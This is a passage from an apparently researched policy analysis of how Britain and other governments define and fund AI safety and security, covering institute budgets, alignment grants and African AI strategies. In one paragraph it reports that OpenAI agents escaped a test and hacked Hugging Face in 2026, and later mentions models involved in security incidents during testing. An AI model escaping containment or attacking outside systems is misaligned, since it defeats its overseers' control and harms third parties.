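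The logic is sound, but it leads to lower standards only if officials accept one kind of test in place of the other. The stronger of Khlaaf and Myers West's two government examples is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was meant to find a way to evaluate large AI models for defence. It ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and, they write, few details of how that unit would test systems. But they also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases", so some people in the armed forces still defended the older standards.

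Their other example, Britain's institute, fits less well. It tests capabilities but does not approve anything for use, and the regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants have kept their own rules. Its capability testing is also unlikely to have taken money from safety engineers. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute received £240 million in 2025 out of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

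The paper is weakest where it treats autonomous AI as largely speculative. That view was easier to defend in 2025, before OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A failure rate per emergency would not have predicted that escape, because nobody knew how often an agent would try. But the incident also supports part of the paper's argument, because containment and access limits are old engineering methods, and better use of them might have stopped the agents. Governments therefore need to fund both kinds of work, and calling both "safety" makes it easier to overlook a shortage of one.

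### Britain's institute before and after the alarm

British ministers gave the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, £100 million in 2023. This starting sum covered no fixed period, so it can't be compared directly with a later year's budget. The first detailed plan appeared in October 2025, eight months after the change of name. The technology department, DSIT (2025), planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30 to "maintain current operations".

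The plan would cut the institute's budget by 9% and then hold it flat for four years, while inflation reduced its value. One would expect an increase if the word "security" had made the institute a higher priority. In the same table, DSIT planned to raise the annual budget of ARIA, an agency for ambitious research, from £184 million to £400 million. The government also set aside up to £500 million, about twice the institute's four-year budget, for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British AI companies.

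The AI Security Institute's staff grew during the period in which it was renamed. It had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by July 2026, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). By then it had tested over 30 advanced models. It recruits partly by pointing to its senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

The department's annual report gives little sign that loss of control was a priority for senior managers. It puts the institute under an outcome called "technology you can trust", for which the only indicator is the share of adults who have recently seen potentially harmful content or behaviour online. The department also lists ten principal risks, including the sudden failure of a research university, and none is about AI systems escaping human control. The list covers threats to the department's own objectives, so the omission doesn't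 prove that officials were indifferent. But the department had no target that the institute's work on control was helping to meet.

In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £120 million for the institute on top of the £240 million already planned over four years. The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, so the annual increase is uncertain. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the wider package to growing concern after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing that summer.

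Kyle's definition was 20 months old by then and nobody had replaced it, but the people in charge had changed. Andy Burnham had become prime minister in July, John Healey was presenting his first Budget as chancellor, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had been given a seat at cabinet. The order of events is much more consistent with crises and ministers determining spending than with definitions determining it.

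The definition may still have affected who received the money. Kyle kept risks from "the models themselves" within the institute's remit, and its researchers spent the next year and a half studying control and self-replication, so ministers already had a team to fund when they became alarmed. If Kyle had limited the remit to risks from criminals and hostile states, ministers might have had to start a new team.

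Money and staff also can't replace access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. It kept its budget and remit, but a foreign government could interrupt its best-known work with a request to private companies.

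Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on testing models before release. They say the staff this frees up could help British firms that check AI systems become trusted suppliers, and could develop ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. If the institute followed this advice, its staff would move to new subjects because access to models had become unreliable, and ministers would have to widen its remit afterwards.

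### What the £500 million covers

In November the Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had put "another £500 million" into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not break down the sum between these purposes.

The funding can be partly reconstructed from the separate announcements. Most of the figures below come from the Treasury. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) adds two more, for a unit to deal with rogue agents and for cyber security in public services.

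| Item | £ million | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Misuse, and disease in general |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Loss of control and misuse |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | 70 | Cyberattack |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Cyberattack |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Loss of control |
| Cyber security in public services | 24 | Cyberattack |
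| Total | 479 | |

The items total close to £500 million only if they include the biosecurity money, which the Prime Minister's Office did not mention in its description. Without it, they total £314 million. Either the description was incomplete or the government was counting something else.

The Prime Minister's Office added that the new money came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. This could refer loosely to the institute's £240 million, or to the Government Cyber Action Plan, which protects public services from hackers and has £210 million in funding, according to DSIT. Because of this ambiguity, an estimate of how much Britain spends on controlling AI could be wrong by more than £200 million.

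Only the £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit is clearly for loss of control. The unit will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Even this money may partly serve another purpose, because the unit will presumably also find agents sent by criminals. Some of the institute's £120 million will pay for research on alignment and control, but the government has not said how much. Loss of control therefore gets between 8% and 33% of the £479 million, depending on how much of the institute's money goes to it.

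The cyber items are also hard to classify. The vulnerability centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and fixing those weaknesses would help against a criminal, a foreign state or a misbehaving AI agent. The Cabinet Office reported that two earlier pilots had helped find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Such patches reduce the harm an escaped agent could do, but they don't make a model more likely to follow its developers' intentions.

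The wider package, worth more than £700 million, also included £60 million to invest in British AI companies. The Treasury promised a further £10 million a year to study how AI will affect jobs. That is research on deployment harm, which the institute's 2025 definition largely leaves to others.

### Grants for alignment and control

Grants are easier to classify than budgets because each call for proposals has a stated subject. The British institute ran calls before and after its name changed.

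In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced £8.5 million for "systemic AI safety". The programme aimed to protect society as AI spread through hospitals, banks and public debate, and the dangers it listed included deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks. The first round offered up to £200,000 per project.

In March 2025, a few weeks after the renaming, the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. That July it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

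The institute's largest grant programme under the name "Security" was about risk from AI systems themselves, while its main programme under the name "Safety" was mostly about misuse and social harm, the opposite of what one would expect from the names. Like the institute's own research, the grants fit Kyle's letter better than the new name.

Public money paid for only part of the Alignment Project. Its partners include Canada's institute, charities and AI companies, so it also reflects what those funders wanted. Outside money may be welcome when government money is limited, but it gives companies some influence over research into their own products.

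### Other governments' institutes

Most other governments publish less detail. Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea's is part of the research institute ETRI, which means larger accounts include much of their cost. The figures below also cover different periods and activities.

| | Money or staff | Breadth of the remit |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £60 million a year planned from 2026/27, plus £120 million | Narrowed in 2025, without bias |
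| United States | Up to $10 million for each of 2024 and 2026 | Narrowed in 2025, mostly to national security and standards |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Broad |
| Australia | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Broad |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre, announced in 2022 | Broad |
| India | ₹205 million over five years from 2024, for all safety work | Broad, with a focus on Indian conditions |
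| South Korea | About 30 staff planned for 2025 | Broad |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Broad, and includes promoting AI |

Broad definitions don't guarantee large budgets. India allotted about $2.5 million to the "safe and trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, or 0.2% of the mission's ₹104 billion, while computing power received 44%. Brazil's national plan allotted R$103 million of its R$23 billion to regulation and governance, and nearly R$14 billion to innovation in business. Colombia's plan was similar. All three governments wrote at length about rights or social harm but spent most of the money on building and using AI.

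These shares understate the effort somewhat, because courts, data protection authorities and consumer agencies have their own budgets. A rule against biased hiring may also cost the state little if companies pay for compliance. Testing frontier models requires expensive computing and staff whom AI companies also want to hire, so a small budget is a bigger problem for work on loss of control than for a law on discrimination.

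Narrow definitions don't predict spending either. Of the two institutes with narrowed remits, the British one has a planned budget of £60 million a year (about $80 million), eight times the American one's maximum. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the American centre works with the NSA and other agencies whose spending on AI tests is secret. But the gap existed before either institute changed its name.

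Congress let NIST, the American standards agency, spend up to $10 million on the AI Safety Institute in the 2024 budget year and up to the same amount on its renamed successor in 2026. These limits don't show how much NIST actually spent, or how staff divided their time among Chinese models, cyberattacks and misaligned agents. They are limited evidence that the new definition changed what the agency did with its money more than how much it had.

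Canada's institute shows how a budget can direct research without a precise definition. Of its C$50 million, C$27 million went to academic research through CIFAR, so university researchers had a large part in choosing the subjects. A government laboratory with the same remit and money might have done quite different work.

China does not appear to have published a comparable sum. The laboratories in its AI safety association already receive money from universities, ministries and companies, so any estimate of Chinese spending on loss of control would require a breakdown of their projects.

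Only two national institutes, those of the United States and Britain, have changed their names, which is too few to isolate the effect of a definition. The United States also changed leaders shortly before the renaming, and Britain did so shortly before the increase in funding. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem, because Britain is richer than India and has Google DeepMind in London. The most useful new evidence would be each institute's yearly spending by research area before and after its renaming. A government could provide this by reporting how much its institute spends on alignment and control, misuse, cyber defence and effects on society.

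### Strategies without budgets

In many African countries, a definition could not yet change how an agency spends its money. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) scored countries on twelve points, including funding, institutions and monitoring. Over half had published or drafted an AI strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or ways to monitor progress. Kenya ranked near the top, partly because of its $1.1 billion budget for AI in general. A large AI budget may include very little for safety, as India's does.

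Zimbabwe launched its AI strategy in March 2026. Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* reports that the strategy has no specified budget and that the government wrote it with UNESCO's help, which an American foundation paid for. African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute* also found no implementation budget, and adds that the proposed regulator has no basis in law.

Outside funders can decide which parts of a strategy go ahead. Google committed $2.1 million to support Nigeria's strategy, and Google, Meta and Microsoft helped organise the workshop behind it. Just Security regards this as a conflict of interest because the companies helped write a framework meant to govern them. It blames the vagueness of the word "development", which can make a company's commercial interest look like aid.

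There is a conflict of interest, but its effect on safety is harder to establish. Without Google's help, Nigeria might have written as little about AI systems themselves as other African governments did. A ministry with no money of its own may also prefer a partly funded strategy to one it can't carry out at all. The clearer problem is that a company has little reason to pay for tests that might keep its own products out of a country.

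Some harms are missing from both the definitions and the budgets. By the time the African Union adopted its strategy, more than 140 Kenyans who had labelled disturbing material for Sama, a contractor to OpenAI, had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Some had earned as little as $1.32 an hour. The African Union's strategy does not mention such workers. Instead of broader aims, Just Security recommends specific duties for companies that do this work, such as mandatory mental health care and independent safety audits. Companies would bear much of the cost, but the state would still need inspectors to enforce the rules.

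African Law Matters proposes that Zimbabwe draft an AI Act within 12 to 18 months to give the regulator legal powers. Parliament would then have to define the regulator's remit in law, and the finance ministry would have a specific body to fund.
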